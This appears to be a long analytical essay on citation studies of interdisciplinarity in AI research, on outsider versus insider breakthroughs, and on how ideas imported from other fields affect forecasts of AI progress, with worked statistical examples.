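*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) covers the longest period, using the Microsoft Academic Graph, another large database of papers, to follow AI research from 1950. Early AI researchers cited philosophy, geography and art heavily, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. The team also reports on its project page, *evolution of AI*, that AI research has come to rely less on psychology and cognitive science. This fits the complaint that AI researchers now exchange fewer ideas with neuroscientists, though it doesn't show how much AI research originally drew on neuroscience.

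Philosophy's share is easy to explain, since McCulloch and Pitts built their model neuron from logic. The shares for geography and art are harder to explain, because it is hard to name a machine learning method that came from either. There were few AI papers in the early decades, so a handful of unusual or mislabelled references might have changed the shares substantially.

*The rise and rise of interdisciplinary research* (Hazra, Singh and colleagues, 2019) traced references among physics, mathematics and computer science in about 1.2 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 1990 and 2017. In 2005–2009, computer scientists cited physics more than mathematics, but later they cited mathematics more. The branches of physics they cited most were quantum physics, by a wide margin, and statistical mechanics, which supplied the equations for the Boltzmann machine. Many of the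 quantum physics citations probably came from people working on quantum computers, not on machine learning.

Hazra and colleagues also found that computer scientists mostly cite recent papers from their own field but older ones from the other two, as one would expect if outside ideas take a long time to arrive. But the study could not detect the longest delays, because it counted only references to papers on the server. This excluded nearly everything written before 1990, including the 1953 paper by Metropolis and his colleagues.

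### Language research and the diversity index

The best evidence that citations have shifted away from other disciplines comes from natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) analysed about 77,000 papers in this field and their 3.1 million references. The share of references going to computer science, including language processing itself, rose from 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020.

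Between 1965 and 2022, linguistics received 7.6% of the references, mathematics 2.8%, psychology 2.6% and sociology 1.0%. Linguistics' share of references to fields outside computer science fell from 60.3% in 2000 to 26.9% in 2020, and mathematics gained much of that lost share.

To put the spread of references into a single number, Wahle and colleagues used a diversity index:

D = 1 − Σ p_f²

Here p_f is the share of references that go to field f, and the sum runs over all fields. Suppose the shares are 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%. Their squares are 0.64, 0.01, 0.0025 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.655, so the index is 0.345. The index is the chance that two references picked at random go to different fields. If every reference goes to one field, the index is 0, and if they are spread evenly over 23 fields, it is about 0.96.

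*We are Who We Cite* reports in its abstract that the index for language processing fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. In the body of the paper, the index for the field's own references falls by 0.18 between 1980 and 2020, which would leave it at about 0.40, and 0.31 is the figure for references that other papers make to language processing. The abstract's 0.31 fits the other data better, because when 83% of references go to one field, the index cannot be higher than 1 − 0.83² = 0.31, however the rest are divided. In both versions, diversity fell considerably, while the average across all 23 fields rose by 0.08.

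Some of this fall is a result of the field's growth. In 1980 only 5% of the references in language-processing papers were to other papers in the field, because there weren't many to cite. The figure rose to 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020. By 2022 it had caught up with the average across fields, so on this measure language processing is not unusually closed.

The share of outside citations can also fall while researchers use more outside work. If a paper with ten references cites four outside works, the outside share is 40%. If a later paper with 40 references cites six, the share is 15%. Wahle and colleagues point out that mathematics and psychology kept or increased their citation diversity while they grew too, so growth probably doesn't fully explain the decline. But those fields were already large in 1980 and had less of their own literature still to build.

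### Machine learning and its neighbours

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend. It covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, divided into general AI, computer vision, machine learning, language processing, and web search. It concludes that all five subfields have come to rely more on outside disciplines.

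Their own measurements give this conclusion little support. They used Shannon's entropy to measure how widely each paper's references were spread across subjects, and found the spread "largely unchanged over time". They also compared how often each group cites itself with what its size would predict. This ratio fell from 2.0 to 0.4 for general AI, which they read as a sign of openness, but rose from 4.1 to 6.2 for computer vision. The ratios cover only citations among the five groups, so general AI's would fall if its researchers cited more machine learning papers, even if they cited no physics papers.

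Li and colleagues report that 30% of machine learning's citations come from statistical disciplines. They don't define the total, but the percentage describes a diagram of citation flows between the five groups and external fields, so it appears to be a share of machine learning's outside references rather than of all its references. If 18% of machine learning's references went to outside fields, as in language processing, statistical disciplines would account for only about 5% of all its references. The category also includes "Statistical and Nonlinear Physics", so it covers more than statistics.

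Read this way, the number agrees quite well with the earlier study. Wahle and colleagues found that when papers on machine learning for language cited work outside computer science, 35% of those references went to mathematics. Li and colleagues also found that machine learning draws on a wider mix of subjects than the other four groups. So the inward turn in language processing may not have happened to the same degree in machine learning as a whole.

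The subject labels may also be unreliable. According to Li and colleagues, computer vision gets more than 40% of its outside input from engineering subjects such as computational mechanics, signal processing and aerospace engineering. Signal processing is a plausible source because an image is a signal, but aerospace engineering is much less likely to be a major source of ideas about recognising images. The database may have mislabelled a group of vision papers.

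*How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examines how much language, machine learning and vision researchers cite one another, using SciTraj, a collection of 32,559 papers published between 2015 and 2024. The researchers inferred links between papers largely from similarities in their text. In the most recent years, each community was linked to its own papers 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as it would have been if authors had chosen papers from the collection at random. When the researchers repeated the calculation with real citations, the ratios were 1.99 for language, 2.26 for machine learning and 2.12 for vision.

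Vision papers make up 30% of the collection, so if vision researchers chose references at random, 30% would be to vision papers. Vision's ratio of 2.12 means the actual share is about 64%. The same calculation gives 65% for machine learning and 82% for language. Language researchers are therefore the most inward-looking of the three, even though their ratio is the lowest. They wrote 41% of the papers, and a group that large can't have a ratio above 2.4.

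Vision researchers cited machine learning slightly more than chance would predict, while language researchers cited vision only 6% as often as expected. Methods seem to pass more easily between some parts of AI than others. However, Muntakim and colleagues counted only references between papers in their collection, so their results cannot show whether researchers in any of the three fields read statistics or psychology.

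### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. The table applies each kind of calculation to the same imaginary language-processing paper, which has 40 references, about the average in Wahle and colleagues' data. Sixteen of the references are to work in language processing, 14 in machine learning and vision, four in information systems, three in statistics, two in linguistics and one in psychology.

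| What is measured | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share going to computer science | (16 + 14 + 4) / 40 | 85% |
| Share going to the paper's own field | 16 / 40 | 40% |
| Statistics as a share of outside references, if information systems counts as outside | 3 / (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) | 30% |
| Statistics as a share of all references | 3 / 40 | 7.5% |
| Self-citation compared with chance, within the three AI communities | (16 / 30) / 0.41 | 1.3 |

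This paper would look insular from the first row alone, but might seem to lean heavily on statistics from only the third. Information systems illustrates the labelling problem because Li and colleagues treat it as an external field, while a scheme with 23 broad fields would normally place it within computer science.

The diversity index depends on the labels in the same way. In the earlier example, with shares of 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%, the index was 0.345. If the database splits the largest field into two fields of 40% each, the index rises to 0.665, even though the references are the same. Indexes can therefore be compared over time within a study, but not between studies that divide science into fields differently.

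The samples also differ. Frank and colleagues covered AI from 1950, when it was hardly a field, while Li and colleagues began in 2000, after machine learning had already absorbed much of statistics. Muntakim and colleagues used a single conference to represent machine learning. Once these differences are taken into account, there is good evidence that the outside share fell in language processing, but no good evidence that it rose anywhere in AI.

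### What a reference is worth

All these studies count a passing mention and a borrowed method as one reference each. Sudharsan, Leto and Pacheco (2026) tried to distinguish the two in *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?*, a study of papers that combine language processing with social science, where one would expect authors to take outside work seriously.

Two experts read 100 cases of one paper citing another and scored, from 1 to 5, how deeply the citing authors had engaged with the cited work. The team then trained a statistical model to predict these scores from the purpose of each mention and the section of the paper in which it appeared, and applied it to 34,956 cases. The predicted score was 1, the lowest level, in 64.1% of cases, and 4 or 5 in only 2.3%. The model matched the experts exactly just 56% of the time, but it was usually wrong by only a point or so, and errors that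 small would not turn the small minority of deep engagements into a majority.

A cited work can have a deep but very specific influence on a paper. One paper kept pronouns in its analysis, although programs often discard such common words, based on research it cited showing that people with depression use pronouns differently. A citation count gives this reference the same weight as one in a long list of related work.

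On average, authors engaged less deeply with outside work than with work from their own discipline. The results were more mixed among the 950 references that the team labelled by hand. Authors took a tool or method directly from 13% of the outside works, compared with 21% of the inside ones, but they built on an idea or method from 11% of the outside works and 8% of the inside ones. The second gap is small, so the safest reading is that authors are less likely to take a ready-made tool from an outside work but about as likely to build on one. The study covered one small area of machine learning, and authors in other areas may behave differently.

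Shallow references make outside influence look larger than it is, but other citation habits make it look smaller. Researchers rarely cite what they learned from a textbook. Someone who trains a network doesn't need to cite a source for the chain rule, and can use stochastic gradient descent without mentioning Robbins and Monro. The most successful imported ideas are the most likely to go uncited, because everyone comes to know them.

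Researchers also tend to cite the colleague who brought an idea into their field instead of the outsider who had it first. Wahle and colleagues raise this as a possible reason for the inward turn in citations. If one machine learning paper cites ten physics papers, and 1,000 later papers build on its method but cite only that paper, the database will contain ten references to physics and 1,000 to machine learning, even though all of those machine learning papers depend on the physics.

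### A test on speech and language

Statistical language processing is a good test because its origin in information theory is well documented. Wahle and colleagues say that researchers with backgrounds in electrical engineering drove the growth of statistical methods in the 1980s.

Yet engineering is not among the four outside fields that language researchers cite most. Linguistics comes first by a wide margin and still received most of the outside references in 2000, more than a decade after statistical methods began to spread. Anyone judging by citations alone would have credited linguistics, even though the new methods replaced its grammar rules.

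Engineering may rank low partly because a program that classifies papers by title might well file Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* under mathematics and IBM's papers on speech under computer science. References to engineers' work would then be counted under other fields. Researchers also cite a discipline for its problems and data as well as its methods. For example, anyone who used the grammatically marked sentences that IBM's group commissioned had good reason to cite linguists. The totals for outside fields also combine all years, and most of the papers are recent, so engineering may have ranked higher in the 1980s.

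Backpropagation is a clearer example of an outside origin that citations miss. The 1986 *Nature* paper cites no control theory, so a citation count would give that field no credit for the method. The references still reflected what had happened, because Rumelhart had rediscovered the method independently. Citations are better evidence of what researchers had read than of where an idea was first worked out.

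## Do outsiders produce more breakthroughs than insiders?

Citation flows cannot show whether outsiders are better than insiders at producing breakthroughs. Two very large studies seem to give opposite answers. One found that authors who published far from their own fields were more likely than usual to write a highly cited paper, while the other found that researchers who moved far from their earlier work were less likely than usual to write one. Both results can be right, because the studies measure different kinds of distance and define success differently.

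### Publishing far from home

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, modelled which ideas researchers tend to combine. They used about 20 million biomedical papers, 541,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. Their model treats each paper both as a set of keywords and as a set of cited journals. It places every keyword or journal in a space of fields that it works out from the data, and expects a set of items h to appear together

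λ_h = Σ_d Π θ_id × Π r_i

times in a year's papers. Here θ_id is the share of item i that belongs to field d, and r_i reflects how popular the item is. The products run over the items in the set, and the sum runs over the fields. Items from the same field therefore go together more often than items from different fields. The surprise of a combination is the negative logarithm of its likelihood.

Suppose there are only two fields, biology and physics, and three equally popular keywords with r = 1. "Enzyme" has a share of 0.9 in biology and 0.1 in physics, "protein" has 0.8 and 0.2, and "laser" has 0.1 and 0.9.

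| Combination | Calculation | Expected frequency | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme and protein | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Enzyme and laser | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.18 | 2.47 |

Shi and Evans tested the model on years that were not in its training data. When given one real combination of keywords and one random one, the model rated the real one more likely at least 95% of the time.

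They used the same space to measure how far a new paper's journal was from the journals its authors had published in before. For each earlier journal, they multiplied its shares by the corresponding shares of the new paper's journal, added up the products, and subtracted the total from 1. They then averaged the results. If the three keywords were journals, an author who had published only in "enzyme" would be at a distance of 0.26 when publishing in "protein" and 0.82 when publishing in "laser".

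In this study, a hit is a paper among the 10% most cited of its year. Biomedical papers from the authors who had travelled farthest were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits, so about 35% of them were. Distance travelled predicted hits better than a varied career or a mixed team did, and the pattern was even stronger in physics. But distant authors still wrote only a minority of the hits. Shi and Evans sorted each year's papers into 30 equal groups, so if the 3.5 figure describes the farthest group, that group produced about 12% of all hits (3.5/30).

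### The pivot penalty

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), by a team led by Dashun Wang and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, reports the opposite result. A pivot is a researcher's move away from the subjects of their earlier work. According to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?*, the team analysed more than 25 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents. They measured each pivot by comparing the journals cited in a paper with those the researcher usually cited.

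This team counted a paper as high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% reached that level, compared with 2.2% of the most distant ones. Patents showed a similar trend. The penalty for distance appeared in almost every field, at every career stage, and whether or not researchers had collaborators. It also appeared when the team compared papers by the same person, so a tendency for weaker researchers to change topics more often can't fully explain it.

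The COVID-19 pandemic gave many researchers a reason to change subject that was unrelated to how their careers were going. Papers on COVID-19 had more impact than average, but they had less impact the farther their authors had moved from their earlier subjects.

### How both results can hold

The studies would often disagree about how far the same person had moved:

| What a physicist does | Distance by journal of publication (Shi and Evans) | Distance by journals cited (Northwestern team) |
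|---|---|---|
| Studies a familiar problem for a physics journal | Small | Small |
| Applies familiar methods and sources to nerve cells, for a neuroscience journal | Large | Small |
| Learns a new branch of biology, but writes for a physics journal | Small | Large |
| Learns a new branch of biology and writes for a biology journal | Large | Large |

The outsider's advantage may come mainly from people who take methods they know well to a new audience, and the penalty from people who have to learn new material. Neither study tested this explanation directly, but it fits some of machine learning's history. For example, Jelinek's group at IBM succeeded in speech recognition by applying the information theory it already knew rather than learning linguistics.

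The definitions of success also differ. The Northwestern team compared each paper with others in its field, whereas Shi and Evans compared each paper with all biomedical papers from the same year. Suppose that, by the second definition, 20% of immunology papers are hits but only 4% of dentistry papers are. A dental researcher who publishes in an immunology journal then has better odds of a hit simply because immunologists cite more.

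Shi and Evans's formula may also exaggerate the advantage by treating a general journal as distant from every field. If the model divided a journal such as *Nature* equally among ten fields, its distance from any other journal would be 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Leading general journals publish many highly cited papers by insiders as well as outsiders, so part of the apparent benefit of publishing outside one's field may come from appearing in those journals.

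Teams complicate the comparison further. Shi and Evans pooled all the journals in which any member of a team had published. A biologist and a physicist who write for a biology journal therefore have a middling distance as a team, although only the physicist is working outside their own field. Their success is weak evidence of how a physicist would do alone.

### Who gets published

Both studies cover only published work, and this probably affects Shi and Evans's results more because their distant authors had to persuade reviewers in another field. Suppose outsiders and insiders each submit 100 papers. Reviewers accept 10 from the outsiders, three of which become hits, and 50 from the insiders, five of which become hits. The outsiders' published papers have a hit rate of 30%, compared with 10% for the insiders', even though the insiders produced more hits from the same number of submissions.

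The patent results fit this explanation. Patent examiners don't defend the boundaries of academic fields, and Shi and Evans found no significant link between distance and hits among patents. They attribute this to inventors working outside their own fields so often that distance is no longer unusual. Under either explanation, the result is a reason for caution in applying findings about science to AI, which is partly a technology.

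There is other evidence that established researchers keep outsiders out. Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* reports that after eminent scientists die, their close collaborators publish less and other scientists publish more. This suggests that these newcomers already had worthwhile ideas but found it hard to pursue or publish them.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants for doctoral programmes were less likely to get in if they were changing discipline. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline appeared to remove about three quarters of this penalty. Those who were accepted were less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to achieve exceptional impact, whereas they should have done better if admissions committees had simply held them to a higher standard. Removing the penalty would therefore not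 necessarily produce more breakthroughs.

Together, the two large studies suggest that forecasters should pay attention when a leading journal accepts an outsider's paper, but should not expect much from the average researcher who has just changed subject.

### Familiar work with a few unusual sources

The most successful papers combine familiar and unfamiliar knowledge, so the choice between insiders and outsiders is partly a false one. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) counted how often pairs of journals appeared together in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers, then compared those counts with the counts after shuffling the citations at random. In 1980, for instance, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* appeared with *Experientia* far more often than chance predicted, but with *Life Sciences* far less often.

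Uzzi and colleagues then grouped papers by whether their typical pair was highly conventional and whether their most unusual pairs were rarer than expected by chance. The table shows how many papers in each group were among the 5% most cited.

| Typical pair of journals | With unusual pairs | Without unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional | 5.33% | 2.05% |

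Unusual pairs helped in both rows, but the best papers were otherwise very conventional. This pattern favours outsiders who work closely with insiders. Unusual pairs appeared in 49.7% of papers with three or more authors, against 36.1% of single-author papers, and the larger teams' other references were just as conventional. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* points out that a narrow specialist can still write broad papers with colleagues from other specialisms. Dashun Wang similarly told Physics World that people changing fields should anchor their new work in the conventions of either the old field or the new one.

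The diffusion models of 2020 combined an idea from physics with an established neural network architecture. But one example chosen with hindsight is weak evidence that such combinations produce breakthroughs, and many unsuccessful papers must have combined ideas in the same way.

Interdisciplinary combinations are also often ordinary. In the 1990s, only 40.1% of the journal pairs that crossed disciplines were rarer than chance predicted. Physics may similarly have become a fairly ordinary source for machine learning.

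*Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* (Larivière, Haustein and Börner, 2015) covers 9.2 million papers that cited more than one subdiscipline. Papers citing two closely related subdisciplines received 26% more citations than average, and papers citing very distant ones received 72% more. In electrical engineering and computer science, the increases were 25% and 146%. These averages partly reflect a few very highly cited combinations of subdisciplines. The study measured which subdisciplines papers cited, not their authors' backgrounds, so it is stronger evidence for the value of distant ideas than for the value of outsiders.

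### Higher risk and slower rewards

Counting citations too early can miss the benefits of novelty. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Jian Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) searched 773,311 articles published in 2001 for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Each new pair adds 1 − COS to a paper's score, where COS measures how often other papers cite the two journals with the same third journals, so a pair with almost no such overlap adds nearly 1.

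They tried the measure on a 2004 paper about a machine that repeatedly slices brain tissue and photographs it inside an electron microscope. The paper cited 19 journals, which makes 171 pairs. Nine of these pairs were new, all joining a materials science journal to journals in biology, and the paper's score was 8.99. The paper did not reach the top 1% of biology papers by citations until 2012.

In the full sample, 89% of papers had no new pairs. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be in the top 1%, but also more likely to have very little impact. They were less likely to be among the most cited in the short run. Most of their extra success came from citations in other fields.

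The timing of rewards could account for some of the pivot penalty. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer listed it among the possible alternative explanations and questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance. Shi and Evans avoided much of the timing problem by testing for hits only among papers published by 2000. Their biomedical data ran to 2009, so every paper had at least about nine years to collect citations.

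Physics Today's *the impact of switching research fields* reports that Tao Jia and his colleagues found that physicists who entered a new field and stayed there tended to be cited more than before. Part of the pivot penalty may therefore apply only to a researcher's first few papers in a new field. Some people who brought outside ideas into machine learning, such as Sohl-Dickstein, had already had time to settle into the field.

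### Other kinds of success

Because a highly cited paper is not necessarily a breakthrough, some researchers prefer a measure called disruption, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing its sources. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) analysed 49 million works and found that those combining existing ideas in more unusual ways tended to be less disruptive. One possible reason is that people still have good reason to cite the original sources of those ideas.

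Kamal and Baten (2025) studied 28 million articles and found that teams with more first-time authors were more disruptive. Surprisingly, these teams also made more unusual combinations, so something else must explain their higher disruption. First-time authors fit the definition of an outsider, but many are students trained in the field they write about. Disruption and citations were negatively correlated overall, so a group that does well on one measure may do badly on the other.

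The evidence on switching topics is also mixed. A 2025 study of 1.4 million scientists, described in the Nature careers feature *What's the best way to change research fields?* (2026), found that those who switched topics tended to introduce more novel ideas. But the feature also cites earlier research in which switchers received fewer citations at every career stage. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2019) found that the most productive scientists switched less than average in roughly the first 12 years of their careers and more than average later. Established scientists may be better able to take the risk of switching, or may have more collaborators to help them.

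Outsiders do best in problem-solving contests. In 2010, Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani published a study of 166 contests in which companies posted scientific problems online and judged the solutions without knowing who had sent them. The farther a problem was from a solver's own field, the more likely the solver was to win. Blind judging removes much of the disadvantage of being unknown. But solvers chose which problems to attempt, so outsiders would usually enter only if they had a promising idea. Companies also had little reason to post problems their own specialists could easily solve.

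Machine learning benchmarks resemble these contests in some ways, but specialists have won some of the most important benchmark competitions. The teams that developed AlexNet and residual connections were experienced in neural networks.

### A test within machine learning

These large studies are a poor guide to machine learning, whose researchers present much of their best work at conferences and release it as software. Shi and Evans studied biomedical papers, physics papers and patents. Uzzi and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and the Northwestern team relied on the journals that papers cite, which leaves out most of the conference papers that machine learning researchers build on. None of these teams counted widely used software as a success.

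In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published between 2003 and 2012 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. The study examined how these researchers fared after AlexNet, when deep learning displaced many older statistical methods. For each year up to 2022, a program compared the titles and abstracts of a researcher's new papers with those of their earlier ones and scored the similarity from 0 to 100. The average score was 41. The study measured a paper's impact by how its citations ranked among papers from the same conference and year.

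Before 2013, researchers who stayed close to their earlier work had about the same impact as those who moved away from it. After 2013, each additional 10 points of similarity to earlier work was associated with a drop of about 1.8 percentile points in impact. The gap was near zero until 2015 and had grown to about 2.8 points by 2022. Researchers who had moved farthest were also the most likely to reach the top 5% or 10%. This pattern is the reverse of the pivot penalty and suggests that moving helps more when the field itself is changing.

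Researchers who stayed close to their earlier work published more, however, by about 0.28 papers a year for every 10 points of similarity. For example, if a researcher writes one paper a year, ranked at the 50th percentile, a researcher with 10 more points of similarity would write 1.28 papers, ranked at about the 48th. Multiplying the number of papers by their percentile rank gives a total output of 50 for the first researcher and about 62 for the second. By this measure, researchers who moved away from their earlier work produced less in total, even though their papers ranked higher.

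The effect on impact is modest and may not be causal. Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013. The more persistent researchers in these pairs ranked only about one percentile point lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers who moved may have been those whose skills happened to suit deep learning. The popularity of their new topics explained only about a fifth of the original gap.

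More importantly, nobody in this sample was an outsider, since everyone had published at a leading machine learning conference before the change. Many of those who moved were adopting a method developed by other machine learning researchers. The results are evidence about how insiders adapt to a new method, not about how a physicist or psychologist who joined the field in 2015 would have done.

A direct test would compare newcomers from other disciplines with researchers trained in machine learning, counting their rejected papers as well as their accepted ones. ICLR, a deep learning conference, makes this possible because it publishes its reviews and many rejected submissions. The test should also record which methods later systems adopted, since a method can improve AI systems without its first paper becoming a hit.

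## Why might an outside origin make a capability jump harder to forecast?

People who forecast AI mostly extend trends. They plot test scores, training compute or the efficiency of methods over time and assume that the line will continue. The argument that imports, meaning ideas or equipment from outside machine learning, spoil such forecasts has five steps:

1. Forecasters watch trends within machine learning.
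2. An import doesn't show in those trends until it arrives.
3. Nobody can tell when it will arrive.
4. It can produce a large gain at once.
5. Forecasts are therefore further off when important advances come from outside.

The conclusion follows if the other four claims are true, but there are good objections to all of them.

### What a trend already contains

Forecasters can look beyond a single field. *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (2020) used citations between patents to map how areas of technology depend on one another. Adding these links made forecasts of patenting growth substantially better than those of standard models. However, the study kept the set of areas fixed, so it left out breakthrough technologies that create new areas. The method also needs a trail of citations, which backpropagation did not leave.

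Forecasts based on trends can also account for outside ideas that no forecaster has heard of. Machine learning researchers have adopted outside ideas for decades, so past trends already include the effects. If researchers keep adopting them at about the same rate, and they are about as useful as before, extrapolation will cover future ones too.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the essayist Scott Alexander makes a similar argument about new methods in general. He says past ones let scaling continue after older methods had stopped turning extra computation into better results. He expects the next one to take over wherever language models stall, and to continue at the same pace. On this view, an imported method would keep a trend going rather than break it. But a suitable method has to be ready when the old one stalls, and a long gap would cause a slowdown that forecasts based on the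 trend would miss.

### How long imports take

The best objection to the argument is that imports have usually taken a long time to matter. The table splits the transfer lag into the years before an import entered machine learning and the years from then until its first large effect.

| Import | Outside work | Early use in machine learning | First large effect | Years before entry | Years from entry to effect |
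|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1960, Kelley's flight paths | 1982, Werbos and Rumelhart | 1989, postcode reader | 22 | 7 |
| Graphics processors | 2000, cards that ran small programs for each pixel | 2004, Oh and Jung's text detector | 2012, AlexNet | 4 | 8 |
| Diffusion | 1997, Jarzynski equality | 2015, Sohl-Dickstein's image model | 2022, DALL·E 2 and its rivals | 18 | 7 |
| State-space models | 1960, Kalman's equations | 2021, S4 | 2023, Mamba | 61 | 2 |

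Several of these dates are debatable. If diffusion is dated from Langevin's equation of 1908, it took 107 years to enter machine learning. Someone who doubts that Mamba had a large effect could use NVIDIA's 2025 hybrid models instead, which would double the last figure to four years.

The imported ideas took between 4 and 61 years to enter machine learning, so nobody could have predicted the timing from the outside work alone. The wait after entry was shorter and varied less, from two to eight years. Alexander counts five years from the transformer, an idea from inside machine learning, to ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product based on one. Once machine learning researchers began using the imported ideas, forecasters had about as much warning as they had for the transformer. They could learn about diffusion without reading physics journals, since the 2015 paper was already a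 machine learning paper.

Future lags may be shorter. Alexander argues that most of those five years went into scaling up, and that laboratories now have the computing power to train a promising new method at full size almost immediately. This is plausible for a method that only needs to be scaled up. But diffusion also needed a better training objective, which more computing power wouldn't have provided.

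Alexander estimates the arrival of the next major method with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. One version puts the chance that the wait ends within t years at

t / (T + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important new method within nine years is 9/18, or 50%, and the chance within three years is 3/12, or 25%. These match Alexander's figures. The same formula gives a 10% chance that the wait will be longer than 81 years. A forecaster can use this estimate to challenge anyone who is sure that a new method is decades away, but it is too vague to predict the year one will arrive.

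### Picking out the idea that will work

An idea can be public without anyone knowing that it will matter. Bibliometricians, who study publication records, use the term "sleeping beauty" for a paper that goes almost unnoticed for years and then attracts a burst of citations. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) found that the most extreme cases were more common in physics, chemistry and mathematics than in other fields, and that these papers tended to become important in a discipline other than their own. It also notes that existing models of how citations accumulate can't predict such late recognition.

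These findings support the claim that nobody can predict when a field will adopt an idea from outside. But *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) summarises earlier work showing that the chance of recognition falls steeply the longer a deeply neglected paper has gone unnoticed. A forecaster can therefore give any particular forgotten paper very little weight. Linnainmaa's thesis on rounding errors comes close to being a "sleeping beauty", a paper recognised only after long neglect. A search for such papers would have missed Kalman's equations, because engineers used them throughout the decades when they had little to do with language.

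Even a good method of screening outside ideas would produce mostly false alarms, because so few of these ideas succeed. Suppose machine learning researchers try 1,000 outside ideas in a decade and five become important. A skilled reader flags four of the five, but also flags 5% of the failures, which is about 50 ideas. Only four of the 54 flagged ideas, or 7%, will matter.

Experts can also choose badly, as Hinton did when he first preferred the Boltzmann machine to backpropagation. Both methods had roots outside the field, so knowing their origins would not have helped him choose between them.

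But a forecaster can predict overall progress without predicting which approach will succeed. An insurer can predict the total cost of next year's fires quite well without knowing which houses will burn down, because there are many houses and each fire is small compared with the total. Whether the same is possible for AI progress depends on the number and size of the advances.

### Does the gain arrive at once?

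New ideas usually start out worse than the methods they later replace, as diffusion did. When diffusion overtook adversarial networks on a standard set of small photographs, it improved the best score by only about 3%. A forecaster who extrapolated from earlier best scores would have lost little accuracy by not knowing about diffusion.

Graphics processors are a better example of an outside origin making a jump harder to forecast. Cireşan's group trained its digit network about 40 times as fast as a conventional processor could. If computing power doubles every two years, a 40-fold gain takes more than ten years, and the group got it by rewriting its software for a card made for gamers. But the effect wasn't obvious to the rest of the field until AlexNet, two years later.

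A large total gain can also arrive slowly. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so it increased gradually as developers built larger models.

### Separating origin from size

A simple model shows when the origin of advances would matter to a forecaster. Suppose better methods make training three times as efficient each year, using the geometric mean because gains multiply. The typical gain over five years is then 3^5, or 243-fold. Suppose also that advances arrive at random, independently of one another, and are all the same size.

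If n advances are expected in the period, the actual number typically differs from n by about √n. This is the standard deviation of a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events. The standard deviation of the total gain, in natural logarithms, is then

ln(243) / √n

which is 5.49 divided by √n. Raising e to that power gives the factor by which a typical outcome differs from the forecast.

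| Pattern of advances | Expected number in five years | Gain from each | One standard deviation, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten a year | 50 | 1.12 | 2.2 |
| One a year | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| One every five years | 1 | 243 | 243 |

In this example, ten small advances a year and one large advance every five years produce the same average rate of progress. With the small advances, the five-year gain will probably be between about 110-fold and 530-fold. With one large advance every five years on average, there is a 37% chance that none arrives in that time and efficiency doesn't improve at all, and a 26% chance that two or more arrive and multiply efficiency by at least 59,049.

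In practice, forecasters also have to estimate the average rate from past data. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) separates forecast error caused by random shocks that accumulate after the forecast from error caused by misestimating the trend. With ten years of past data, misestimating the trend raises the factor for small advances from 2.2 to about 2.6. The effect is much larger when advances are large and rare. If one arrives every five years on average, a ten-year record has a 14% chance of containing none, in which case the forecaster would conclude that methods never improve.

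The calculation so far does not depend on where the advances came from. If ten of the 50 small advances were imports, the factor would still be 2.2. If small inside advances instead raise efficiency 81-fold over the five years, and one import every five years, on average, triples it, the typical total is still 243-fold, but the factor rises to 3.5. The imports account for only a fifth of the progress, measured in logarithms, but about three quarters of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). The factor would also be 3.5 if the rare threefold advances came from inside the field and the small ones from outside.

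Forecast error also depends on how visible advances are. If forecasters could identify half of the rare advances in time to include them, the factor would fall from 3.5 to 2.7. An outside origin therefore widens forecast error only if imports are larger, rarer or less visible than other advances. The transfer lags suggest that imports have not been much less visible once machine learning researchers began to use them. The transformer, the largest measured gain in language-model methods, came from inside machine learning.

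### A few large insights or many small ones?

The model's two extremes roughly match the two sides of a long dispute about AI. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued online about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would leave everyone else behind, a scenario they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange.

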